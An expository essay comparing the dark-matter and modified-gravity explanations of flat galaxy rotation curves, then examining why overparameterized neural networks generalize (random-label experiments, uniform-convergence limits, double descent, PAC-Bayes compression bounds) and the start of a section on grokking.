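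The American astronomers Vera Rubin and Kent Ford published measurements of the rotation of the Andromeda galaxy in 1970. Over the next decade they and others found that in many spirals, as in Andromeda, orbital speed stays roughly constant with distance from the centre, a pattern astronomers call a flat rotation curve. Radio astronomers traced it in hydrogen gas far beyond the visible stars. Counting from 1970, the anomaly is now 56 years old, as old as Mercury's anomaly was when Einstein explained it.

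### What a flat curve requires

A star on a circular orbit of radius r and speed v needs an acceleration of v²/r. Newton's law supplies GM(r)/r², where M(r) is the mass inside the orbit. (This is exact for a spherical galaxy and close enough far outside a disc.) Setting the two equal gives

v = √(GM(r)/r)

Beyond the visible matter M(r) should stop growing, so the speed should fall as 1/√r. The solar system follows this rule. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and moves about 5.5 times more slowly. If v stays constant instead, the same equation gives

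M(r) = v²r/G

and the enclosed mass has to grow in proportion to distance. The table applies both formulas to a galaxy with 60 billion solar masses of visible matter and a flat speed of 176 kilometres per second. A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years.

| Distance from centre (kiloparsecs) | Speed from visible matter alone (km/s) | Mass needed for 176 km/s (billions of Suns) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 114 | 144 |
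| 40 | 80 | 287 |
| 80 | 57 | 575 |

### The case for unseen matter

The usual explanation is that each galaxy sits inside a massive halo of dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light. Rotation curves alone would be weak evidence for this, because an astronomer can choose a halo to fit almost any curve, much as Seeliger could arrange his dust to fit Mercury's orbit. The case for dark matter is stronger because it also explains observations unrelated to galaxy rotation.

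In 1933 the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky found that galaxies in the Coma cluster were moving so fast that the cluster should have flown apart, unless it contained far more mass than its light suggested. Astronomers using X-ray telescopes later found hot gas in such clusters that outweighs the stars several times over, but most of the mass is still unaccounted for. Estimating a cluster's mass from how much it bends the light of galaxies behind it gives a similar result.

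The Bullet Cluster consists of two galaxy clusters that passed through each other. Their gas clouds collided and slowed down, while the galaxies, with wide gaps between them, kept going. Most of the visible mass is in the gas, so without dark matter the bending of light should be centred there. Maps published in 2006 instead showed two main concentrations of mass near the galaxies, where matter would end up if it rarely collided with anything. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, note that observations of such collisions also limit how strongly dark matter can interact with itself.

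The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Before then, light and ordinary matter formed a single hot fluid. Gravity pulled the fluid into denser regions and the pressure of light pushed it out again, which created sound waves. Dark matter would respond to gravity but not to the pressure, so it would strengthen the compressions relative to the rebounds. Faint hot and cold patches in the background preserve this pattern, and cosmologists use their strengths at different sizes to calculate the amounts of ordinary and dark matter separately. Lahav and Massimi put ordinary matter at about 5 percent of the universe's content and dark matter at about 25 percent. The amounts of light elements that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang independently support the low figure for ordinary matter.

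### The case for a different law

The Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, in 1983. It adds a constant of nature, an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, the value given in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025). That is roughly an eighty-billionth of the acceleration of a falling stone. Well above a₀, Newton's law holds. Well below it, the true acceleration g is larger than the Newtonian value g_N:

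g = √(g_N a₀)

Substituting GM/r² for g_N and v²/r for g gives v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r. The distance cancels, leaving

v⁴ = GMa₀

where M is the visible mass alone. The speed far from the centre is therefore the same at every distance. For the galaxy in the table:

1. The visible mass is 60 billion Suns, or 1.19 × 10⁴¹ kilograms, so GM is 7.97 × 10³⁰ in metric units.
2. Multiplying by a₀ gives 9.56 × 10²⁰.
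3. The fourth root is 1.76 × 10⁵ metres per second, or 176 kilometres per second.

The formula uses the same a₀ for all galaxies, so nobody has to choose a halo for this one. It implies that a galaxy with 16 times the visible mass rotates twice as fast, and measured galaxies follow this relation closely over a wide range of masses. Milgrom also predicted that galaxies with thinly spread stars would depart from Newton's law even near their centres. Astronomers had measured few such galaxies in 1983, and later observations agreed with this prediction. By Lakatos's standard, Milgrom's change to the law was progressive, because it predicted new facts and some proved true. Dark matter theorists have to explain why halos that contain most of the mass follow the visible matter so closely. Their simulations of galaxy formation produce similar relations but depend on uncertain assumptions about how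 stars form and blow gas out of galaxies.

MOND avoids the problem that defeated Hall's modified law, which fitted Mercury's motion but not the Moon's. Even Neptune's acceleration is more than 50,000 times a₀, so MOND should barely affect the planets. But it fails in clusters of galaxies, where visible matter supplies only about half the pull needed, even with MOND's stronger gravity. Its supporters have to add unseen matter there, perhaps neutrinos or ordinary matter too faint to detect. If that matter rarely collides, it could also account for the Bullet Cluster. The collision therefore does not rule out a new law of gravity, though it does rule out one that makes all unseen matter unnecessary.

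Milgrom's original formula also could not predict the microwave background, because it was not relativistic. In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic version that fits the background, but it includes extra fields that behave much like dark matter in the early universe.

### Searches for dark matter particles

If dark matter consists of particles, they should be passing through the Earth all the time. Experimenters usually assume a local density of 0.3 GeV per cubic centimetre. A GeV, used here as a unit of mass, is slightly more than the mass of a proton. If each particle weighs 100 GeV, there are about three in every litre. Occasionally one might strike an atomic nucleus and make it recoil.

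LUX-ZEPLIN, or LZ, looks for such recoils in 10 tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A recoil produces a flash of light and frees some electrons, which an electric field draws upward to make a second flash. The two flashes help distinguish nuclear recoils from the far more common electron recoils caused by ordinary radioactivity. According to Kahlhoefer and colleagues, *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) provides the leading limits for particles with masses from about 9 GeV to thousands of GeV. For a 40 GeV particle, it limits the effective target area of each proton or neutron to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres. XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China have set limits seven to eight times weaker.

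The DAMA/LIBRA experiment in Italy has claimed a dark matter signal for more than two decades. The Earth's speed through the dark matter halo should change over the year, and the experiment's event count rises and falls yearly. If dark matter were the cause, other experiments should have detected it too, under most of the usual assumptions. COSINE-100, which uses the same sodium iodide as DAMA/LIBRA, found no significant excess.

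On 1 September 2026 LZ announced a single event that looks like a xenon nucleus recoiling with about 248 keV (thousand electronvolts) of energy. The event came from an exposure of 2.84 tonne-years, in a region where the experimenters expected almost no background. After they allowed for the many models they had tested, the result was 2.6 standard deviations from what background alone would give, and background would produce a result at least this extreme about 0.5 percent of the time. The Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK-led analysis behind intriguing dark matter results* (2026) puts the dark matter particle's mass at 200 GeV or more if the event is real. LZ spokesperson Rick Gaitskell said "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter" in SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026).

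The event's importance depends on the background estimate, which for its region is 0.0106 events. Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026), in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, examined the electron-recoil part of that estimate. An electron recoil with the same total signal would typically leave about 1,240 free electrons, while this event left about 270. In LZ's released model, an electron recoil of that energy has about a one in eight million chance of looking like this event. But they constructed other distributions that match the model's average, spread and skewness exactly and its central range to about 1 percent, and the probability differed by a factor of more than 100,000. A mismatch of less than half a percent was enough for electron recoils to contribute as much as the whole quoted background. They claim only that the published calibration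 cannot exclude these distributions, not that any of them is physically correct. Their argument weakens the case for a particle, but more data from LZ would be better evidence than more analysis of a single event.

Finding no recoils would not refute dark matter, because the expected number depends on how strongly the particles interact with ordinary matter, and the evidence from galaxies and clusters requires only that they have gravity. Each stricter limit excludes some proposed particles, and theorists can then propose ones that interact more weakly. This resembles Lakatos's story of the physicist who always has another hypothesis, except that independent evidence supports the missing mass.

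### The dispute over wide binary stars

Wide binaries, pairs of stars thousands of astronomical units (AU) apart, offer a test of gravity in which dark matter should have almost no effect. The gravitational acceleration from a star like the Sun falls to a₀ at about 7,000 AU. *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* estimates that the dark matter inside such an orbit has about a hundred-thousandth of the stars' mass. A proven anomaly would therefore be evidence against standard gravity itself, as *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025) notes.

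In MOND, the pull of the whole Galaxy on a binary star weakens the departure from Newtonian gravity but does not remove it. According to *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026), common versions of the theory predict gravity 1.35 to 1.40 times as strong as Newton's. Orbital speed varies as the square root of that factor, so the two stars should move up to about 18 percent faster relative to each other than Newton's theory predicts.

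Researchers have reached opposite conclusions when testing this with the third data release from Gaia, a European spacecraft that measured the positions and motions of stars. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* (2026) reports an anomaly in 36 pairs with accurate velocities in all three dimensions. A month later, *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) reported none in pairs within 130 parsecs of the Sun, and found Newtonian gravity up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND in its cleanest sample. In July, *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae and Yoon, 2026) re-examined how data are selected and how hidden companions are treated, and again found the anomaly. Makarov used a different measure on 103,169 Gaia pairs and found no sign of MOND.

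The disagreement is mostly about auxiliary assumptions. A faint third star close to one member of a pair adds to that star's motion, which can look like stronger gravity. Gaia also measures positions on the sky far better than distances along the line of sight, so researchers have to infer how far apart the two stars are. When Saad and Ting reanalysed the 36 pairs, changing only the method for this step moved the estimated strength of gravity from 1.12 to 1.56 times Newton's, so the sample cannot be used to decide between the theories. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* also argues that assumptions about orbit shapes and hidden third stars can combine to create a false signal. It sets out a method of analysis before Gaia's fourth data release, so that nobody can choose the method after seeing which answer it gives.

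### Neptune or Mercury

Lahav and Massimi set the dispute beside older cases in which scientists had to choose between something new in the world and a new theory:

| Observation | New entity | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Neptune | Bessel's modified gravity, ruled out |
| Orbit of Mercury | Vulcan, ruled out | General relativity |
| Beta decay | Neutrino | Failure of a conservation law, ruled out |
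| Flat rotation curves | Dark matter? | MOND? |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | Dark energy? | Modified general relativity? |

In this comparison, dark matter corresponds to Neptune, and modified gravity to general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit. Lahav and Massimi conclude that cosmologists will know only in hindsight which explanation is right. They think the evidence for general relativity justifies keeping the current paradigm until it is proved false. Science News adds that history contains precedents for both outcomes, so nobody should cite only those that favor one side.

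Lahav and Massimi's advice is sensible as a guide to where most researchers should work, but an astronomer in 1890 could have used the same argument to keep looking for Vulcan, since Newton's law also had excellent support then. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* objects that general relativity's success in strong gravity does not guarantee that it holds at very low accelerations. Lahav and Massimi also want a clearer account of what makes a paradigm well supported, beyond people being used to it.

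The columns of their table also overlap. A dark matter particle would probably lie outside the Standard Model, so it could leave general relativity intact but require a change in particle physics. The relativistic version of MOND changes the law of gravity and also adds new fields. As with beta decay, the classification depends on which theory one means.

Dark matter is the more likely explanation because it has broader support than Vulcan had. Clusters and the microwave background both point to much more matter than astronomers can see, whereas the case for Vulcan rested on Mercury's orbit and some doubtful sightings. But all the evidence for dark matter comes from gravity, and Kahlhoefer and colleagues, who work on searches for the particles, accept that it may be a placeholder for physics that nobody yet understands. If several detectors found the same particle, that would confirm dark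 matter as Galle's observation confirmed Neptune. A wide-binary anomaly that persisted under a method fixed in advance would show that standard gravity fails, though clusters might still need unseen matter. If the binaries instead proved Newtonian, the common versions of MOND would be very hard to defend, but theorists could still try versions with a smaller effect on binaries.

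## Why networks that can memorize noise still generalize

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random. When trained on real labels, the same networks also do well on new data. Many researchers concluded that the theory of generalization had failed and that deep learning needed a new one. Others think a little-used part of the existing theory already explained the result.

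### What the theory led people to expect

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits known examples will also work on new ones. Its main results are generalization bounds, which have the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + penalty

and hold with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, over the random choice of training examples. The penalty allows for luck. A large enough class of models will contain some that fit the examples by chance, so the penalty grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the number of examples, n, increases.

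Two measures of complexity became standard. The VC dimension, which takes its name from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number d such that the class can split some set of d points into two groups in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match coin flips. Give each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the model h in the class that matches these labels best, and average the result over many sets of flips:

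Rad = E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

For models that output +1 or −1, Rad is near 0 if the class is very simple and equals 1 if it can match any labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the two bounds as

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + O(√(d log n / n))

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad + 3√(log(2/δ)/2n)

where R(h) is the model's error on new data, R̂(h) is its error on the training data, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and O(…) leaves out a constant factor. Both bounds cover every model in the class at once, a property that mathematicians call uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces this approach to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and describes it as the earliest and most popular way to prove generalization.

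Both penalties depend on what the class could fit, not on which model training selects. If the class can match any labels, Rad is 1 and the second bound is above 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless, which researchers call vacuous.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, republished an experiment that first appeared in 2016. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. AlexNet and a reduced version of Inception are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two were plain networks with one or three layers of 512 units. The experimenters then replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might carry the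 label "airplane", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without weight decay or other precautions against overfitting:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
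| Plain, three layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With true labels, all four networks classified every training image correctly. Random labels had no relation to the images, so accuracy on new images fell to about 10 percent, the rate for guessing among ten classes. But the networks still fitted the random training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a few times longer. The number of parameters did not predict which networks generalized well. When trained on true labels, the largest of the four was much less accurate on new images than both convolutional networks.

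The networks also fitted images with scrambled pixels and images of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily with the fraction of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent accuracy on random training labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

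These results made the standard bounds vacuous. Networks that can match random labels have a Rademacher complexity close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can produce any outputs on n examples of k numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 weights are enough to memorize any labels for all 50,000 images, about a twelfth of the parameters in the smallest network they tested. A class of networks that can memorize any labels for these images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, which makes √(d log n / n) at least about 3.3.

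Inception generalized even without precautions such as weight decay, which might otherwise have explained generalization by keeping the networks from using their full capacity. Its test accuracy on true labels was 89.05 percent with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 85.75 percent with neither. AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on, but the other networks that Zhang and colleagues tested this way still fitted them completely or nearly so. Uniform stability, a measure of how much one training example can affect the result, can't explain why some networks generalize and others memorize, because it doesn't depend on the labels and so has the same value for both.

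The theorems were still correct, because a vacuous bound allows any error rate and so does not predict a high one. In Laudan's terms, the networks' good generalization was a non-refuting anomaly. But people had concluded more from the theory than it proved. For example, Wilson cites a standard textbook which warns that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

### Bounds that grow with more data

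The random-label experiment did not rule out bounds that depend on the network that training produces. A network might be simpler, in some measurable way, after training on real labels than after training on random ones. According to the essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, researchers proposed several such bounds between 2016 and 2019. Many used the size of the trained weights, or their distance from their starting values, divided by the margin between the scores of the right answer and the next best.

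Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested these bounds on a five-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. They stopped each training run once the network classified 99 percent of the examples correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples, n, increased, the test error fell as n^−0.43, but the weights grew so much that the bounds rose as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of 4.8. The bounds did better when the network processed more examples per training step, so their failure depends partly on the training settings.

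They then constructed a simple case in which no bound based on uniform convergence can work. It can be followed with a little arithmetic:

1. Each example has a class y, either +1 or −1, a few signal inputs that reveal the class, and D inputs of pure noise, each with a variance of 32/D.
2. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero. One round of gradient descent adds up the training examples, each multiplied by its class. The signals reinforce each other, and the noise adds up to a random pattern.
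3. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 towards the right answer, and the noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, that is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
4. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 towards the right answer, because the weights contain that example's own noise. If someone reverses the sign of the noise, it contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

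The classifier therefore gets every example in the reversed training set wrong while getting nearly every new example right. Random noise is as likely as its reverse, so the reversed set is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but this fraction cannot include all the reversed ones. The bound must therefore hold for some reversed set on which a classifier has 100 percent error, despite having almost no error on new data, so its penalty must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which are accurate.

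Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a real network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, although its error on new points was small and kept falling with more training data. They conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new points, but they make a uniform bound too loose to be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether such bounds could work for networks with weight decay.

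### Double descent and its precursors

Textbooks usually describe test error as a U-shaped curve. Error falls as added parameters let a model capture more of the real structure in the data, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall in error. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. This pattern, called double descent, seemed to contradict the U-shaped curve. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues studied it in deep networks in 2020.

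Physicists had seen double descent thirty years earlier. Wilson traces it to papers by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and 1990, followed by others in 1991 and 1993. Belkin and colleagues also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees and use no neural network.

A linear model shows why the error can fall again. Let X be a table with n examples and d features, y the list of right answers, and w the weights, so that an exact fit requires Xw = y. When d equals n, there is normally only one exact solution. It has to reproduce every accident of the training data, often with large positive and negative weights that magnify the noise in new examples. When d is larger than n, there are infinitely many exact solutions. Gradient descent that starts from zero goes to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights:

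w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

In Wilson's demonstration, each feature is the right answer plus independent noise. The solution with the smallest weights spreads weight over many features, so its prediction is roughly an average of many noisy copies of the answer. Averaging 100 copies cuts the noise to a tenth. Adding features therefore improves the predictions, even though it gives the model more ways to fit the training data.

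Small weights are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method and got a test error of 1.2 percent. Processing the images first with a set of standard filters halved the error to 0.6 percent, even though the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

### Wilson's case that nothing needed rethinking

Wilson argues that a soft preference for simple solutions explains double descent, the success of very large models, and benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. Such a preference favours the simpler of two models that fit the data equally well, but doesn't exclude complicated models as a hard restriction would.

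His main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. The fitting procedure minimizes the error on the data plus a charge for each coefficient wⱼ:

error + Σ 2ʲwⱼ²

The penalty doubles with each power of x, so a coefficient on x¹⁵⁰ is penalized about 10⁴⁵ times as heavily as a constant term of the same size. If the points lie on a line, the procedure fits a line. It uses higher powers only when the data require them, but it can still fit pure noise exactly. In a similar test by Wilson with powers up to x¹⁵, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial on three problems, with 10 to 100 training points.

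The polynomial shows that memorizing noise and generalizing are compatible outside deep learning. It can't show that networks generalize for the same reason, because Wilson put the preference for simplicity into the polynomial himself. Zhang and colleagues' networks generalized even without any added charge for complexity. For networks, Wilson relies on a theorem that applies however the preference arises, the countable-hypothesis bound:

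R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here P(h) is a weight that the user assigns to each possible model before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. The proof is short:

1. For one fixed model, the chance that its error on new data exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Allow each model a failure probability of P(h)δ, and solve for the t that gives this probability. The result is the square root above.
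3. The failure probabilities of all the models add up to at most δ, so with probability 1 − δ the bound holds for every model, including the one that training selects.

A user who expects simple models can give more weight to those with short descriptions. If a model fits in a computer file of C bits, the user can give it a weight of about 2^−C, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693C. With 50,000 examples, and leaving out the small terms for δ and for marking the end of the file, the penalties are:

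| What the file contains | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 memorized random labels from ten classes | 166,096 | 1.07 |
| One million uncompressed 32-bit parameters | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |

A network with a million parameters gets the penalty in the first row if it compresses to 10,000 bits, whereas counting its parameters would give the useless bound in the last row. The middle row shows that the bound passes the random-label test. Random labels have no pattern to exploit, so a network that reproduces them all almost always needs at least the number of bits in that row, which makes its bound vacuous.

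PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, extend this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how much the distribution after training differs from the one chosen beforehand. This measure is smaller when many neighbouring models work equally well. Wilson dates countable-hypothesis bounds to 1984, so both tools are much older than the random-label experiment, and he concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

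### How much the bounds guarantee

Inception, trained without precautions against overfitting, reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data and 85.75 percent on test data, a gap of 14.25 percentage points. For the simple formula's penalty to be that small, the whole network would have to fit in about 2,900 bits, or 366 bytes, roughly the length of three sentences.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved both the formula and the compression. They trained networks to change only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions, so the file had to store just one number per direction. They rounded these numbers to a few values and used shorter codes for the common ones. Wilson cites their best result for CIFAR-10, a guarantee that the error on new images is at most 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent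 probability. The table gives this result and others, with the error from guessing for comparison:

| Images | Guessing (%) | Bound with weights chosen in advance (%) | Bound with weights based on part of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The 16.6 percent figure is weaker support for Wilson than it looks. Lotfi and colleagues used part of the training data to choose the weights P and the rest to calculate the bound. They point out that testing the model obtained from the first part on the remaining data already gives a comparable guarantee. That is close to an ordinary test on held-back images, which can show that a network generalizes but not why. They consider bounds with weights chosen in advance more informative, and for CIFAR-10 that bound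 is 58.2 percent. This is well below the 90 percent error rate from guessing, so it proves that the network learned something general, but it leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained.

Better evidence for the explanation is that the bounds change as it predicts. Scrambling the pixels of the images made the networks harder to compress and worsened the bounds, while starting from a network already trained on other images improved them. The bounds were also much tighter than those in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which gave a bound of 96.5 percent for ImageNet and described its own bounds as far from tight.

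The method has since spread to language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first useful bounds for such models and found that larger ones compressed better. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extended the bounds to a model with 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents as examples. It noted that the earlier bounds covered compressed models that wrote poor text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived bounds that improve predictably as models and their training data grow together, partly because rounding the parameters of larger models reduces their accuracy less. *Non-vacuous Generalization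 Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses models that learn from rewards for answers a program can check.

Some of these guarantees remain weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model's measured loss was 7.37 bits, and guessing at random among all tokens would give a loss of 15.62. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, the measured loss 6.43 and the loss from random guessing 17.97.

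### Compressed networks and the ones people use

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that many of these bounds may not hold for the original networks. The result for the language model LLaMA2, for example, applies to versions that store each parameter in two bits. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer language-model bounds are not compression bounds. His first answer is reasonable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues, whose methods include rounding the parameters after training.

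Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example strengthens the objection. Setting the noise weights in their classifier to zero leaves a classifier with few weights that generalizes well and has a useful bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no uniform-convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier. The countable-hypothesis bound is such an argument, since it covers all models at once and its proof also works in the other direction. They find that the PAC-Bayes bounds in use also fail in their examples. Wilson's paper does not discuss their result.

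The two accounts are still more compatible than their titles make them sound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression may remove the tiny irregularities from a trained network. If so, Wilson's bounds explain why the simple part that remains generalizes, but not why the irregularities do so little harm in the full network that people use.

The bounds also don't explain why training finds a compressible network. Someone has to train and compress the network before calculating its bound, so the bound can't predict what training will find. Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions occupy larger regions of the space of possible parameter settings, because many of their parameters can vary without much effect on the output. As networks grow, these regions may grow faster than those of solutions that overfit. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until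 they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that the bias toward simplicity comes largely from the networks themselves. But Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models are biased toward simpler solutions, and he writes that research on how scale produces this bias is at an early stage.

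### Whether the old theory is dead

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reached a very different verdict from Wilson's. The essay uses "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to neural networks and derive bounds that explain their behaviour in practice. Its author recalls that early in 2016 researchers were cautiously optimistic that they would find the sense in which networks are simple. The random-label experiment then showed that no measure based only on the class of models and the training method could work. When asked, the author suggested that the older measures would have been vindicated if networks had failed to fit random labels, or had needed perhaps 100 times as many training steps to do so. The sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, argues that Nagarajan and Kolter then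 defeated the bounds researchers had proposed in response, and that nobody has found a satisfactory replacement.

One commenter replied that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered PAC-Bayes and a related method that divides a large class into simpler ones and penalizes the more complex of these more heavily. On this view, a theorist in 2016 should have concluded only that training is somehow biased toward simplicity and that researchers had yet to find the right measure of it. Another commenter recommended Wilson's paper. The author later became slightly more positive about some newer mathematical work on very large networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) presents this field as an emerging theory of its own.

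The commenter is right about the history. The essay is convincing about VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the bounds based on the size of the weights, but these were only the theory's most popular tools. The author admits that the title exaggerates. The demand in the sequel is still fair, and the commenter does not meet it, because knowing that some measure of simplicity must exist is much less than having one that gives accurate predictions for ordinary networks.

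One author compares the random-label result to Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about 20 million years old, which was far too young to fit the evidence from biology. Kelvin could not have corrected the estimate with the physics he knew, because the Sun's energy source was nuclear. The author expects that explaining deep learning will also take a new insight. But Kelvin's physics gave a definite, wrong number, whereas the VC bounds were true but uninformative, and other bounds from the same theory were more informative.

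As a puzzle about statistical learning theory, memorization belongs with the anomalies that scientists resolved within existing theory. The theory's theorems still hold, but researchers had to drop the assumption that a model is only as simple as the class it comes from. Laplace similarly kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption of constant temperature. The PAC-Bayes tools also meet Zahar's test, because nobody designed them to explain why networks that can memorize noise generalize. But the agreement with observation is far looser than Laplace eventually achieved, and researchers still have no consensus. *Wait, you mean many people don’t already see things this way?*, a 2026 comment, notes that they continue to propose rival explanations of generalization.

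The older theory was never meant to solve the separate problem of why gradient descent on large networks finds compressible solutions. Ten years after the random-label experiment, nobody knows whether the answer will follow from known mathematics or need new concepts.

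## Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly while doing little better than guessing on new data, and generalizes only much later. Grokking concerns the order of events during training, whereas the random-label experiment compared networks at the end of training.

Power, Burda and colleagues reported this in *Grokking* (January 2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so the number after 96 is 0. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from the examples how the numbers were related. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible division problems and tested it on the rest.

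Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which engineers usually take as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop training.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, each 1 percent cut in the data raised the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95 percent of the table.

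### An expectation without a theorem

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) write in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that grokking violates the expectation that a network will stop changing much once its training loss has settled at a low value. Power and colleagues write more broadly that the generalization of very large networks "defies intuitions derived from classical learning theory". Neither group names a theorem that grokking contradicts. Generalization bounds limit a network's error on new data, but they do not specify when during training that error falls.

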